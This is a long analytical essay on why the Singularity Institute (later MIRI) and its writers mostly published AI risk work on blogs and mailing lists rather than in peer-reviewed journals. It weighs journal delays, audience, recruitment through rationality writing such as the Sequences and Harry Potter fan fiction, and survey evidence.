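# The case for bypassing academic peer review in early AI risk research

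## What did early AI risk researchers publish, and where?

AI risk researchers study how very capable AI systems could harm humanity and what their builders could do about it. Between about 2000 and 2013, much of the early argument came from the Singularity Institute, a small American non-profit, and the writers around it. The Institute, abbreviated SIAI or SI in documents of the time, renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. These writers published most of their work on mailing lists, on blogs and in the Institute's own reports. Little of it went through peer review, in which independent experts assess a manuscript before a journal or conference accepts it. Some supporters defended this way of working and others wanted to change it. Luke Muehlhauser, a supporter who later ran the Institute, argued both sides in quick succession.

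### How a paper gets into a journal

An author sends a manuscript to a journal's editor, who may reject it at once or send it to referees, usually two or three researchers who know the subject and whose names the author normally never learns. The referees know who the author is in single-blind review but not in double-blind review. They report on whether the conclusions follow, whether the author has dealt fairly with earlier work, and whether the paper adds anything to it. The editor then accepts the paper, rejects it, or asks the author to answer the criticisms and resubmit, often to the same referees. After a rejection, the author can start over at another journal.

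Rejection is an ordinary part of academic publishing. One academic's year-end blog post, *2012* (2012), lists four papers published or accepted that year and nine rejections, including rejections without review. Three more manuscripts were still under review. These figures cover only one person's year, and a single paper can be rejected several times before it is accepted, so they are of little use for estimating the odds for any given manuscript.

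A commenter on Muehlhauser's 2011 post *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* argued that peer review helps readers in two ways. The criticism usually makes the paper better. Acceptance also gives readers outside the specialism some evidence that the author has not misdescribed a rival theory or picked only the convenient literature, which they cannot judge for themselves. Another commenter replied that a lot of refereed papers are plain wrong. I think most working academics would say that both are right, and that how much acceptance tells a reader depends on the journal and the field.

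Several other kinds of publication matter here, and they differ in who has read the text before the public does.

A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly before a journal accepts it, or instead of publishing it in a journal. It need not have been peer reviewed, though it may be later. The commenters' favourite example was Grigori Perelman, who posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in topology, as preprints in 2002 and 2003 and did not submit it to a journal. Other mathematicians wrote up the proof for refereed publication.

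A technical report is a paper that the authors' own organisation publishes without outside refereeing. The organisation may be strict or lax about what it issues, and outsiders can't easily tell which. MIRI still labels some recent items in its website's publication list as technical reports, and others as preprints.

Chapters in edited volumes fall between reports and journal articles in the strictness of their review. The editors choose a theme and generally invite the contributors. They may send the chapters to referees, but they have usually reserved a place for each invited author, and they want the book to be published. Standards vary even more among conferences. The big computer science conferences can be as selective as good journals, while a small meeting on a new subject may accept most submissions.

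The same text can appear in more than one of these forms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's co-founder and for years its main writer, announced a draft of "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" on a mailing list in April 2002. The draft later became a refereed book chapter.

### The Institute, its websites and its Oxford counterpart

Yudkowsky founded the Institute in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology on a public wiki. Its stated purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean both a very capable AI whose goals are good for humanity and the study of how to build one. By 2010 the Institute instead described its job as developing the theory of safe self-improving AI and fostering a research community around it.

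Its first publications came out in numbered versions, like software. Yudkowsky released version 0.9 of *Creating Friendly AI*, a long document on the design of such a system, in April 2001 and version 1.0 in June. An earlier document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, went from version 2.0a to 2.2.0 in four months. His 2004 paper on Coherent Extrapolated Volition proposed that an AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought better. All of these went straight onto the web, as did his later paper on timeless decision theory, a theory of rational choice.

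Discussion took place on the SL4 ("Shock Level Four") mailing list, which carried its first message in February 2000, some months before the Institute existed. The list covered superintelligent AI, existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) and transhumanism, the movement for using technology to go beyond human biological limits. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told the list that the Institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them with a book on rationality.

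The economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote there extensively about reasoning, probability and AI. His posts became known as the Sequences. In February 2009 he used them as the seed material for a new community site, LessWrong, and he finished the series that April. Overcoming Bias also hosted one of the longest arguments of the period. In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion, the hypothesis that an AI able to improve AI would rapidly lead to intelligence far above the human level. The exchange existed only as blog posts until the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published it as an e-book in 2013.

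Very few people did all this work. When Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed the Institute in February 2011, the Institute reported four full-time employees, a handful of fellows who received room, board and in some cases a small stipend, and total spending of around $500,000 a year. It also ran the Singularity Summit, an annual public conference. Singularity University, a separate organisation founded in 2008, took over the Summit in December 2012, and the Institute agreed to change its name to reduce confusion between the two, as MIRI's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) explained.

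The Future of Humanity Institute, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's research group at Oxford University, worked on the same risks but took the academic route. Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* places the founding of both institutes between 2000 and 2012, when the subject was closely connected with transhumanism. Bostrom wrote papers for journals but shared them before publication. He posted "The Superintelligent Will", on the goals a superintelligent agent might have, before it appeared in *Minds and Machines*, a philosophy journal. Both groups put their papers on their own websites, and Bostrom's usually went to referees as well.

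The two groups also knew each other. Timelines' *Timeline of the rationality community* records that an early snapshot of Overcoming Bias included Bostrom among its contributors. Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute also wrote a journal article with Bostrom.

### How complete was the bypass?

The Institute published nothing in peer-reviewed journals until 2012. In early 2011, Muehlhauser wrote that it had no publications in established peer-reviewed journals, which he thought very unusual for a ten-year-old research institute. However, in *Three new papers on AI risk*, he later counted five peer-reviewed publications from 2000 to 2011: three book chapters and two conference papers. Yudkowsky wrote four of them, and Daniel Dewey, a research associate rather than a staff member, wrote the fifth.

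When Muehlhauser made his complaint, the record was probably even shorter, consisting of three chapters by one man. Both conference papers come from a 2011 meeting on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), and the Institute was still preparing for that meeting when Karnofsky interviewed it.

The three chapters also appeared in books whose editors were already interested in the Institute's work. Two are in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. The third is in a volume co-edited by Ben Goertzel, who became the Institute's director of research in 2007. Muehlhauser lists all three as peer reviewed, and the editors' interest does not show that they accepted the chapters without scrutiny. Still, it means that before 2011, editors with no prior interest in the Institute's work had hardly ever considered it.

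The count omits some of the work that the Institute's people presented at academic meetings, such as a 2009 conference paper on machine ethics by Shulman, Henrik Jonsson and Nick Tarleton, which appears in Timelines' *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications*. Muehlhauser gives no reason, but perhaps he did not regard that conference as refereed. Adding a few more papers of this sort would make little difference, since the documents that made the Institute's case at length, from *Creating Friendly AI* to the Sequences, were all self-published.

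The record changed in 2012, by which time Muehlhauser was executive director. MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* announced that its fellows and associates had more peer-reviewed publications forthcoming that year than in all previous years combined. Muehlhauser had listed eight. Four of them appeared that year, and these were, by his count, the first journal articles in the Institute's history. Four additional conference papers brought the 2012 total to eight, compared with five in the preceding twelve years. Of the four delayed publications, three came out in a Springer volume in April 2013, and the last, a chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky on the ethics of AI, appeared in a Cambridge handbook in 2014.

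The Institute sought academic publication before 2012, though the record from those years is thin. Anna Salamon's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (2009), which invited LessWrong readers to live and work with the Institute's staff, lists writing conference and journal papers among current projects. It also lists a history of successful academic paper-writing and an understanding of how journal submission works among the points in an applicant's favour. In the February 2011 interview, the Institute told Karnofsky that it was pushing to get into traditional academic journals, partly for the prestige. It attributed its lack of impressive results so far to frequent changes of direction. One example was Flare, a programming language it began developing in 2001 and dropped in 2003.

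The Institute had no rule against journals, and from at least 2009 some of its staff were trying to write for them. But people usually worked out their ideas in conversation and on mailing lists, then wrote them up for the web, and for most of the decade nobody submitted the results to a journal. The arguments for leaving it at that came mostly from around 2011 and 2012, when the habit was already old, so even the good ones may not be the reason people adopted it.

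### The documents in the dispute

The argument over publishing runs through a handful of LessWrong posts and the comments beneath them:

- **December 2009 to January 2010.** The comment thread under Salamon's call, where readers questioned how the Institute worked and whom it wanted. The call was up by 1 December 2009, the date on which a reader copied Salamon's text to SL4, and people were still commenting in January.
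- **Early 2011.** Muehlhauser's post urging the Institute to publish in mainstream journals, with advice on how to do it. He was then a supporter with no post at the Institute.
- **By 12 April 2011.** His short sequel, *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*, which gives four considerations on the other side and hardly develops them.
- **11 May 2012.** Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which explains why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute to donors. Muehlhauser had read and commented on a draft.
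- **June 2012.** An essay by Alyssa Vance, a LessWrong contributor, against academic papers as a forum for discussing Friendly AI. Muehlhauser replied on 20 June in defence of writing papers, and added that he no longer agreed with either of his 2011 posts.

Muehlhauser therefore took both sides at different times, and his 2012 position was more than a return to his first one. By then he was responsible for the Institute's output. He valued papers because writing them improved the work and because of the readers they reached, but he agreed with Vance that nearly all discussion of Friendly AI happened outside them.

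Four reasons for bypassing review recur in these exchanges. Journals are slow, and writing for them takes a lot of resources. Blogs and websites reach more people. Academia rewards conformity and the wrong kinds of work. And the Institute needed to find and recruit people trained in rationality, whom it had mostly met through its own websites. Critics mainly complained that no outsider had seriously tested the Institute's claims, and that outsiders could not easily follow the work or judge how far to trust it.

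## Was journal publication too slow and too costly?

Supporters of the bypass meant two different things when they called journals slow. One was latency, the wait between finishing a text and getting it to readers. The other was labour, the hours an author spends reading the literature, matching a journal's style and answering referees. A paper can sit in an editor's queue for a year while its author does almost no work on it. Muehlhauser conflated the two in early 2011, when he wrote that the Institute's researchers could work more quickly if they did not have to read hundreds of mostly useless papers and then write to the mainstream's expectations. His complaint was about labour, which posting drafts online does not reduce.

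### How long journals took

Vance argued in the June 2012 essay against papers that publication delays hold back work on Friendly AI, because its ideas depend on one another in long chains and nobody can build on an idea until it is out. Vance compared the publication cycle to the release cycle of software, which determines how soon developers hear about their mistakes and can fix them. A LessWrong author could get comments within hours and post a reply the next day. Vance conceded that long formal documents take time to write wherever they appear, but the web was quicker for those too. Yudkowsky answered Karnofsky's LessWrong critique of the Institute with another long document in about three weeks.

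A commenter under Muehlhauser's April 2011 post had looked up the delays at several journals and put the average at well over a year, approaching two. Better figures came in 2013. For *The publishing delay in scholarly peer-reviewed journals* (2013), Björk and Solomon took 20 articles from each of 135 journals, working backwards from the end of 2012, and compared the dates of submission, acceptance and publication. These are their averages for some of the fields, in months:

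| Field | Submission to acceptance | Acceptance to publication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 4.7 | 4.2 | 8.9 |
| Physics | 5.2 | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 5.1 | 13.3 |
| Arts and letters | 7.2 | 7.0 | 14.2 |
| Business and economics | 10.8 | 7.0 | 17.7 |
| All nine fields | 6.4 | 5.8 | 12.2 |

The table has no rows for philosophy or computer science. Vance described most of the Institute's recent papers as philosophical, so the nearest match is arts and letters, at a little over 14 months. But the averages are a poor guide to any single paper. Field accounted for only 12% of the variation in time to acceptance, and more than half of the variation was between articles in the same journal, partly because authors differ a lot in how fast they revise.

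The commenter's figure of two years was therefore too high for journals in general, but about right for some of the leading ones. A study of about 250 papers published in top economics journals in 2012 and 2013, described on a World Bank blog, found that acceptance alone took just under 25 months on average. Economics has since become faster. Economists now wait about seven months for acceptance and biochemists about two, according to *Publishing Fast or Slow* (2024), a guest post on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen.

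Nearly half of the delay that Björk and Solomon measured came after acceptance, while finished papers waited for typesetting and a place in a printed issue. This part of the delay was already disappearing. Seven journals in their sample had been open access from the start and mostly published each article as soon as it was ready. They took six months in total, including less than two months after acceptance. Seven journals are a small sample, but publishing articles as soon as they were ready plausibly explains the shorter wait.

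### What rejections add

All of these figures count time from when the paper was submitted to the journal that finally accepted it, so they leave out the months spent at journals that rejected it earlier. Most journals forbid authors to submit the same manuscript elsewhere at the same time, so a rejected author has to begin again.

In a simple model, every journal accepts the paper with probability *p* and takes *d* months to decide. The author needs 1/*p* submissions on average, so the expected wait for an acceptance is *d*/*p* months. If *d* is 4 months, the average wait is 20 months when *p* is 20% and 80 months, or nearly seven years, when *p* is 5%. Waits would vary widely, and even at 20%, about a quarter of papers would still have no acceptance after two years and six journals.

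The model assumes that the chance of acceptance is the same at every journal and that one decision doesn't affect the next. It also assumes that a rejection takes as long as an acceptance, and that the author resubmits immediately, never improves the paper and never gives up. Several of these assumptions make the wait look too long. Editors reject many unsuitable papers quickly, without sending them to referees. Authors revise between submissions and usually move down to less selective journals. Someone who tries two journals that accept 5% of submissions, and then journals that accept 30%, can expect to wait about 20 months rather than 80.

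The assumption of a single *p* errs in the other direction. If half of all papers have a 35% chance at each journal and the other half have 5%, the average chance is still 20%, but the average wait rises from 20 months to about 46 because the low-chance papers wait so long. Even without any bias among referees, the Institute had some reason to expect its papers to be in the low-chance half, because its subject was strange to most editors and most of its authors had no university posts.

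In an informal check that circulated among effective altruists a few years after Vance's essay, João Fabiano put the acceptance rate at the top five philosophy journals at 3 to 5%. In the same discussion, another writer described a co-authored 2012 paper that five journals rejected before a sixth accepted it. The paper was still awaiting publication after Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had become a bestseller. Nobody seems to have measured the total time from first submission to publication, including rejections, for papers on AI risk.

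### Preprints and the wait that remains

Muehlhauser replied to Vance that readers faced hardly any of this delay. The Institute posted most of its peer-reviewed papers on its own website when they were written, months before the academic publisher released them. Researchers also didn't depend on the papers to make progress. The day before he replied, Muehlhauser had spent three hours discussing Friendly AI with Yudkowsky, Anna Salamon and the researcher Paul Christiano, and he thought they had covered more ground than a 20-page paper could.

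Several commenters with academic experience said that other fields work in much the same way. Researchers discuss an idea with colleagues, write a draft, and post it on a personal website the day they send it to a journal. The journal version comes out later, and few specialists first learn of the result from it. Björk and Solomon mention that physicists do the same with preprints and economists with working papers.

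A preprint eliminates the wait for anyone willing to read an unrefereed draft. Readers who hold off until a journal accepts the paper still have to wait, and the 2011 commenter who cited the long delays warned that refusing to look at unpublished research would hold them back. Perelman's proof shows how long the wait can be. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered him its prize only in 2010, seven years after the last of his preprints, because its rules required a published solution to stand unchallenged for some years.

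Vance answered Muehlhauser well by asking why the Institute bothered with journals at all if its readers came through its website. Muehlhauser's reasons for publishing in journals were clarity, credibility and busy readers who use peer review as a filter. Whether those benefits were worth having depends on how much work they took.

### The work of writing for a journal

In the early 2011 post that urged the Institute to publish, Muehlhauser described what a journal version of Yudkowsky's paper on Coherent Extrapolated Volition would have required. Yudkowsky had introduced "volition" with an example in which you pick box A because you wrongly believe it holds a diamond, but in his sense you want box B, where the diamond is. Philosophers already described such cases by saying that you want the box as a means and the diamond as an end. They also had a large literature on what people would want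 if fully informed. A journal would expect the author to adopt one version of that vocabulary and cite the people who use it. Yudkowsky also used "extrapolation" both for correcting someone's mistaken beliefs about how to get what they want and for changing what they want, and the author would have to separate the two.

That was only the second step of six. The first was to learn the style, which Muehlhauser said takes reading hundreds of journal articles. Later the author sends a good third draft to the philosophers it discusses, waits a month or two for comments, revises, and submits to less prestigious journals first. Muehlhauser acknowledged that he had never published in a philosophy journal, and was passing on what published authors had told him. He had just left his job in IT, which gave him eight hours a day for this kind of writing.

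Yudkowsky replied in the comments that only he and Carl Shulman at the Institute could write such papers. He was busy with a book, and he was not sure the subject was Shulman's highest priority. He thought hiring a professor to supervise a postdoc might work but would not be easy. This was a serious objection for an organisation with four full-time employees, and probably the best practical reason anyone gave for not publishing in journals.

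It did not stay true for long. Other commenters had proposed that volunteers do the literature searches, and one of them nominated Muehlhauser. By 2012 he was running the Institute with remote research assistants, and it was publishing far more refereed papers. His arrival may not be the only cause, since the Institute was already trying to publish in journals in February 2011. Still, the skills were evidently scarce but obtainable, and the Institute could have looked for them earlier if it had wanted them.

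The burden of journal publication also depends on the alternative. When Muehlhauser listed time, money and expertise among the reasons against journals in April 2011, a commenter asked how much more a journal article took to produce than the same article written for the web. Vance thought that a well-organised blog post with citations took fairly little effort. Muehlhauser disagreed, noting that Yudkowsky found such work very difficult and that Yudkowsky's 2004 paper contained no citations at all. If Muehlhauser was right, most of the work was in the scholarship, which a careful web essay would also have needed. Peer review itself would then have added only the work of following house style and going through rounds of revision.

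That remainder can be large. Vance had just spoken to a graduate student who spent hundreds of hours over a year getting one paper published. Muehlhauser answered that academics put up with this because their careers depend on particular journals or on satisfying their advisers, while the Institute's researchers did not have those constraints. If a journal wanted 30 hours of revisions that did not improve the paper, they would go elsewhere. He had used the helpful comments on two of his own book chapters and ignored the rest.

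Authors can limit the labour by withdrawing a submission, but they don't recover the hours already spent, and a new submission restarts the wait. An author with a preprint online can accept that delay more easily than one without. A young academic who needs the publication to get a job can't accept it, so the graduate student's experience is weak evidence about what the Institute would have faced.

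### Yudkowsky's case against waiting for a verdict

Yudkowsky's posts of May 2008 made a more ambitious argument on speed, about how long a scientific community takes to make up its mind. *Faster Than Science* (2008) argues that scientists as a group use evidence inefficiently. They change their minds for bad reasons as well as good ones, and it takes extra evidence to cancel out each bad reason. Yudkowsky asked whether an individual or a small group could reach the right answer sooner, and argued that some must, or science would have no good hypotheses to test.

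His reasoning depends on the number of possible answers. Suppose the right equation is one of about four billion candidates, the number that 32 binary digits can specify. Raising its probability from one in four billion to 10% requires evidence strong enough to double its odds about 29 times. Going from 10% to 90% requires only about six more doublings. A scientist who proposes the right equation before the decisive experiment must therefore already have had most of the evidence, even without knowing it. Until the experiment is done, the scientist can rationally know something that the profession has not confirmed.

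Yudkowsky put the complaint about speed more bluntly in *The Failures of Eld Science*, a short story in which a teacher in the future asks his students why the early quantum physicists went wrong. The teacher's answer is that they "thought it was acceptable to take thirty years to solve a problem".

The argument about evidence is sound as far as it goes, but it starts from scientists who turned out to be right. People who settle on a wrong equation may feel just as sure, and they have no way to tell that they skipped the work. To know how far to trust such judgments, one would need to count the failures too. A commenter on the sequel, *Einstein's Speed*, asked what share of the people who tried Einstein's method had been right, and suggested Marx and Freud as two who were not. Yudkowsky had similarly warned in the post itself that people remember whoever got there first, and that armchair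 reasoning has often failed.

His main example is also disputed. He thought physicists lagged behind the evidence when they were slow to accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs. By one commenter's account, they had good reason to wait, because the original theory was unsatisfying and became attractive only after physicists developed the theory of decoherence, which explains why we see a single outcome.

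In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky also advised against relying on pure reasoning unless experiments are too costly or dangerous, and recommended practising on questions where you later find out whether you were right. Experiments with superintelligent AI are too dangerous, since nobody could safely build one to see what happens. For the same reason, the subject offers almost none of the feedback that the practice requires, so AI risk researchers cannot easily check whether they are good at this kind of reasoning.

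Even if the whole argument is right, it supports acting before a community agrees, which is compatible with submitting papers. Einstein published general relativity in 1915, four years before the eclipse observations that persuaded the public, and was confident of it throughout. Waiting six months for two referees is also a much smaller obstacle than waiting thirty years for a profession to agree. The Institute turned out to have enough time to publish. If Yudkowsky had begun submitting his 2004 paper when he wrote it, even the 80-month wait in the pessimistic example would have ended around 2011. He could not have known he had that long, and someone who expected superhuman AI within a few years had more reason to hurry.

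### Speed in 2026

The case for publishing quickly is much stronger today for claims about what AI systems can do. Developers now release stronger models every few months, while papers took almost nine months on average to go from submission to publication even in chemistry, the fastest field that Björk and Solomon measured. A paper on what the leading models fail at could easily be out of date before it appeared. An argument about what goals a superintelligent agent would have does not go out of date in this way, and most of the Institute's early work was of that kind.

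Preprints remain the obvious remedy, but arXiv, an important preprint server, has restricted what its computer science section accepts. A LessWrong commenter once urged the Institute to put its decision theory on arXiv, since anyone could post there without peer review first. On 31 October 2025, in a notice titled *Attention Authors*, arXiv announced that the section would consider review articles and position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results, only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. 404 Media reported that the reason was a flood of low-effort papers, many of them AI-generated, that arXiv described as "little more than annotated bibliographies".

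The rule does not apply to ordinary research papers, so a paper with new theorems in decision theory could still be posted at once. Much of the early writing on AI risk would probably count as position papers if submitted to that section now, and would have to pass review before appearing on arXiv. Stanford authors can instead use the Stanford Digital Repository, which offers an immediate DOI, a permanent identifier that makes a preprint easy to cite. Authors without a university can still post on their own websites, as the Institute did, but they have to find their own readers.

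## Did blogging build an audience and recruit researchers?

By 2009 the Institute and the writers around it had a mailing list, several websites and a busy community blog, so they could find readers without journals. Supporters argued that these were also the better readers, because the people who mattered for AI risk did not read academic journals. They also argued that most people reason badly about AI risk until they have learned to reason better in general, so the Institute should teach rationality first and then look for researchers among the readers who stayed.

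### The readers Yudkowsky wanted

Yudkowsky made the audience argument in the comments under Muehlhauser's early 2011 post. He suggested that a paper in a philosophy journal would only let academics discuss an idea without losing face, and that the author would still have to write a separate essay for anyone who wanted to understand it, including philosophers. Most commenters who replied disagreed, and several said they found academic philosophy quite readable. Muehlhauser asked whether Bostrom's journal articles needed rewriting, and Yudkowsky granted that Bostrom writes clearly.

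He still maintained that "philosophers are not the actual audience." He wanted to reach the general public and competent researchers in artificial general intelligence, and he thought the Institute could probably ignore anything philosophers had written only for each other. He saw some case for reaching his audience indirectly, through journals, as long as nobody mistook publishing in them for the goal.

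Muehlhauser replied that the researchers Yudkowsky had in mind read *IEEE Intelligent Systems* and *Minds and Machines*. That was probably optimistic, since most people who built AI systems in 2011 followed the big computer science conferences. Few would have read a philosophy journal, though they had no particular reason to read LessWrong either.

Some AI researchers had certainly noticed the Institute. In July 2012, Muehlhauser defended it against Karnofsky's criticisms in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, and pointed out that the latest edition of the leading AI textbook spent several pages on AI risk. The textbook discussed Yudkowsky by name and ignored machine ethics, a much larger academic field. Muehlhauser presented this as an endorsement, and it more or less was one. However, the work by Yudkowsky that the textbook cites is his 2008 chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*,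 one of the few pieces he had put through review.

The blog seems to have reached AI developers later. In a late 2024 fundraising post called *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, the organisation that runs LessWrong claimed that ideas from the site had heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies, which it listed as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepMind and xAI. The claim is believable, although a fundraising appeal is not a neutral source. It supports the audience argument better than the recruiting argument, because those leaders were racing to build very capable AI, while the Institute had wanted people to work out how to make it safe first.

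### A poll on papers and posts

In June 2012 Vance argued that virtually nobody reads most academic publications and that people outside universities often can't get them. Muehlhauser agreed that hardly anyone read the journals themselves, but said that far more people read the same papers on the two institutes' websites. Vance also said that papers carry prestige only within a narrow part of society. Muehlhauser answered that the Institute cared an unusual amount about that part.

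The next day, in *What Would You Like To Read?* (2012), Vance asked LessWrong readers to imagine that someone at the Institute had a new idea that took about ten non-technical pages to explain, and to choose the format they would be most likely to read through. Each format had its own comment, and readers voted by raising that comment's score. A blog post finished with 54 net votes, an academic paper with 20, a static web page with 5, a recorded speech with 4 and a book chapter with 2. The mailing list, the wiki and the slide presentation all ended below zero.

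Readers objected immediately. One pointed out that people who like blog posts were more likely to see the poll, since it was in a blog post, and his comment got 40 net votes. Another asked people to vote if they thought the format was terrible, and got 34. Vance had emailed some mailing lists to reduce the bias, but it's hard to believe this fixed it. A commenter also noted that Muehlhauser's claim was about a small group of highly valued readers, whom the poll didn't identify.

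Papers came a clear second in the poll, even though it was tilted against them. One reader said he was about three times as likely to browse a paper all the way through as a blog post, but a hundred times as likely to read every word of the post. That should probably worry an author who wants readers to follow a chain of argument. Several other readers liked posts for the discussion underneath, which a journal can't offer.

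### Teaching rationality first

Yudkowsky planned to recruit through rationality before he wrote the Sequences. In 2003 he told the SL4 list that he hoped to attract programmers with a book on the subject. In *Rationality*, an essay on what different causes could gain from teaching people to think better, he described the decision as close to desperation. His own project was an extreme case of a cause that people need some training to appreciate. After years of getting bogged down, he "explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists", meaning he set aside the original task to work on what it depended on.

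He told an interviewer in 2011 that he had spent several years failing to interest people in AI research before realising that he had to go back and explain the basics. A charity for saving the world through AI research, he said, could not compete with one that treated rare diseases in cute kittens unless donors knew about scope insensitivity, the tendency to feel about as strongly about a small number of victims as about a huge number. Donors also had to know that people judge risks and benefits by how they feel about them, and to ask how much good an extra dollar would do. He added that the Institute had been growing faster and attracting more interesting people since he began explaining all this.

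The argument is that people reject the case for working on AI risk partly because of ordinary errors in reasoning, which they can learn to correct. If they learn on neutral subjects, they will be able to apply the skill to AI. Some who do will accept the case, and a few of those will have the mathematical ability to do the research. Yudkowsky accepted that most of the people he taught would work on other things, and he advised supporters of every cause to stop promoting their cause while they were teaching.

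*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* took the same lessons to people who would never read an essay on probability. Yudkowsky published this fan fiction as a serial, from February 2010 to March 2015 according to Timelines. Harry, whose adoptive father is a scientist, treats magic as something to investigate. Early on, before a professor tries to levitate one of his parents, he makes both of them say what result would prove them wrong. One critic of Vance's poll, who had evidently absorbed the lesson, quoted that scene to argue that Vance should have agreed on the design with Muehlhauser beforehand.

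There is a little evidence that regular readers reasoned better than others. LessWrong's 2012 community survey asked whether a large hospital or a small one has more days on which over 60% of the babies born are boys. The answer is the small hospital, because small samples vary more. In the original psychology study, 22% of people got it right. Among the third of survey respondents with the weakest ties to the site, 75% did, and among the third with the strongest ties, 93%. Adjusting for intelligence reduced the gap between these two groups only from 18 percentage points to 16.

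But the Sequences draw heavily on this kind of psychology, so many regular readers had probably seen the puzzle or one like it. People who enjoy such puzzles may also be the ones who keep reading. Knowing or enjoying these puzzles has little to do with being able to judge an argument about superintelligent AI.

In the 2011 survey, about 38% of respondents had read at least three quarters of the Sequences, but only 16.5% picked unfriendly AI as the most worrying catastrophic risk. In 2012 the share was 13.5%, behind engineered pandemics and environmental collapse. Some respondents may have taken AI very seriously and still thought a pandemic more likely, particularly as the 2012 question included disasters that humanity might recover from. Still, most of the people who came to learn rationality did not adopt the Institute's priorities.

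This may not have mattered for recruiting. If 1% of the 1,090 respondents to the 2011 survey had gone to work for the Institute, its staff would have grown from four to about 15.

A later remark by Yudkowsky is harder to reconcile with the argument. In a 2023 interview, he relayed reports that ordinary people were more willing than the people he had talked to before to accept that building such AI was a bad idea. If so, they didn't need two years of blog posts to see the problem. But by then they had seen chatbots that could hold a conversation. Nobody could have shown them that in 2006, so the teaching may have been more useful then, and doing research on the problem also takes more than worrying about it.

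### Why the research had to wait

Karnofsky asked in 2012 why an institute devoted to Friendly AI spent most of its time on other things. Muehlhauser replied that it had been building a movement because it could not yet do the research. A serious team would need at least a few million dollars a year, he wrote, and the Institute had recently been spending about half a million. The team would also need exceptional mathematicians, so enough smart, altruistic people had to care about AI risk that a few of them would be suitable. He thought LessWrong, the Harry Potter serial and the Singularity Summit were the way to get the money and the mathematicians.

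Muehlhauser considered the Sequences the best tool he knew for producing aspiring rationalists, and he thought the serial had been surprisingly good at catching the attention of mathematicians and computer scientists. He also credited the Summit with bringing in Tomer Kagan, who became a donor and board member, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who went on to write two academic papers on the singularity. He said it was only his impression that the Sequences and the serial had together raised more awareness of AI risk than a set of clear and precise academic papers would normally have done.

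It is a reasonable defence of outreach, because an organisation that cannot pay researchers, and does not know any who would come, has to fix that before it can publish much. But it doesn't show that outreach had to take the form of blogs and fiction. Muehlhauser also saw papers as a recruiting tool. Weeks earlier, the first reason he gave Vance for the Institute's papers was that they could interest smart people whom cheaper methods did not reach.

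Muehlhauser, one of the Institute's most important recruits, had read a little of the futurist Ray Kurzweil and thought the subject rather silly. The arguments of Yudkowsky, Chalmers and I. J. Good, the mathematician who described an intelligence explosion in 1965, then persuaded him. He left his job in IT because the Institute accepted him as a visiting fellow. Chalmers had published his argument in an academic journal, so a public conference, a journal article and a blogger may all have helped recruit him.

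### How readers reached LessWrong

The community surveys asked people how they had found the site. The organisers published the answers of 1,090 people in *2011 Survey Results*:

| Route to LessWrong | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Already reading in the Overcoming Bias days | 302 | 27.7% |
| Another blog | 259 | 23.8% |
| *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* | 196 | 18.0% |
| A friend | 121 | 11.1% |
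| A search engine | 96 | 8.8% |
| A class in school | 1 | 0.1% |

The Harry Potter serial had been running for less than two years and had already brought in a quarter of everyone who had arrived since Overcoming Bias. It is hard to think of an academic paper that has done anything similar. But these readers were less active than the others. According to a commenter who analysed the 2012 data, they were younger and more often students, and their comments had earned fewer votes per month on the site. He thought it was not yet clear that they were contributing much.

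Not all readers studied the material. In 2011, 23% said they had read nearly all of the Sequences, while about 30% had only glanced at them or never looked at them. Many readers never wrote anything on the site.

The readership was also narrow, since 89% of the respondents were men. Philosophy journals would not obviously have done better. In João Fabiano's informal check of the top five, women had written 3.6% of the articles, while David Lewis alone had written 6.3%.

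Readership is a poor measure of how many people took up the work. The surveys had no question about whether readers had changed jobs because of the site, and they counted people who came for advice on procrastination the same as future colleagues. Still, LessWrong sometimes led readers to help. In the argument under Vance's poll, a reader, Paul Crowley, offered to help the Institute produce its papers in formats other than PDF. A regular commenter who was already preparing those papers for Muehlhauser asked him to get in touch, and Crowley replied that he had sent the emails.

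### What people in the field said had influenced them

Better evidence on who took up the work comes from a 2020 survey by Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, of people who were doing or considering longtermist work. This work aims to improve the long-run future, and reducing AI risk is a big part of it. Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that staff and advisers invited only people whose careers they expected to do an unusual amount of good, and that 217 of them answered a long set of questions between September and November.

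The survey first asked people to name whatever had most increased the good they expected to do, which could include a parent or a medical degree. They then rated 34 organisations, bodies of writing and meeting places. Open Philanthropy gave an influence 1 point each time someone said it had helped slightly, 3 if it had helped and 10 if it had helped a lot, and subtracted the same amounts if it had hindered them. It also gave more weight to answers from people whose careers it thought were especially valuable.

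The top group of influences, which stayed the same however the staff did the calculation, included Yudkowsky's writings, Bostrom's writings and the Future of Humanity Institute. LessWrong was in a second group, which scored well on some measures and much less well on others. That ranking understates the blog's influence, because the survey asked people to count Yudkowsky's posts separately from the site. The published report gives no order within the groups, so it doesn't show whether Yudkowsky or Bostrom mattered more. But Yudkowsky, who mostly bypassed journals, and Bostrom, who mostly used them, were each about as important to the respondents as whole organisations.

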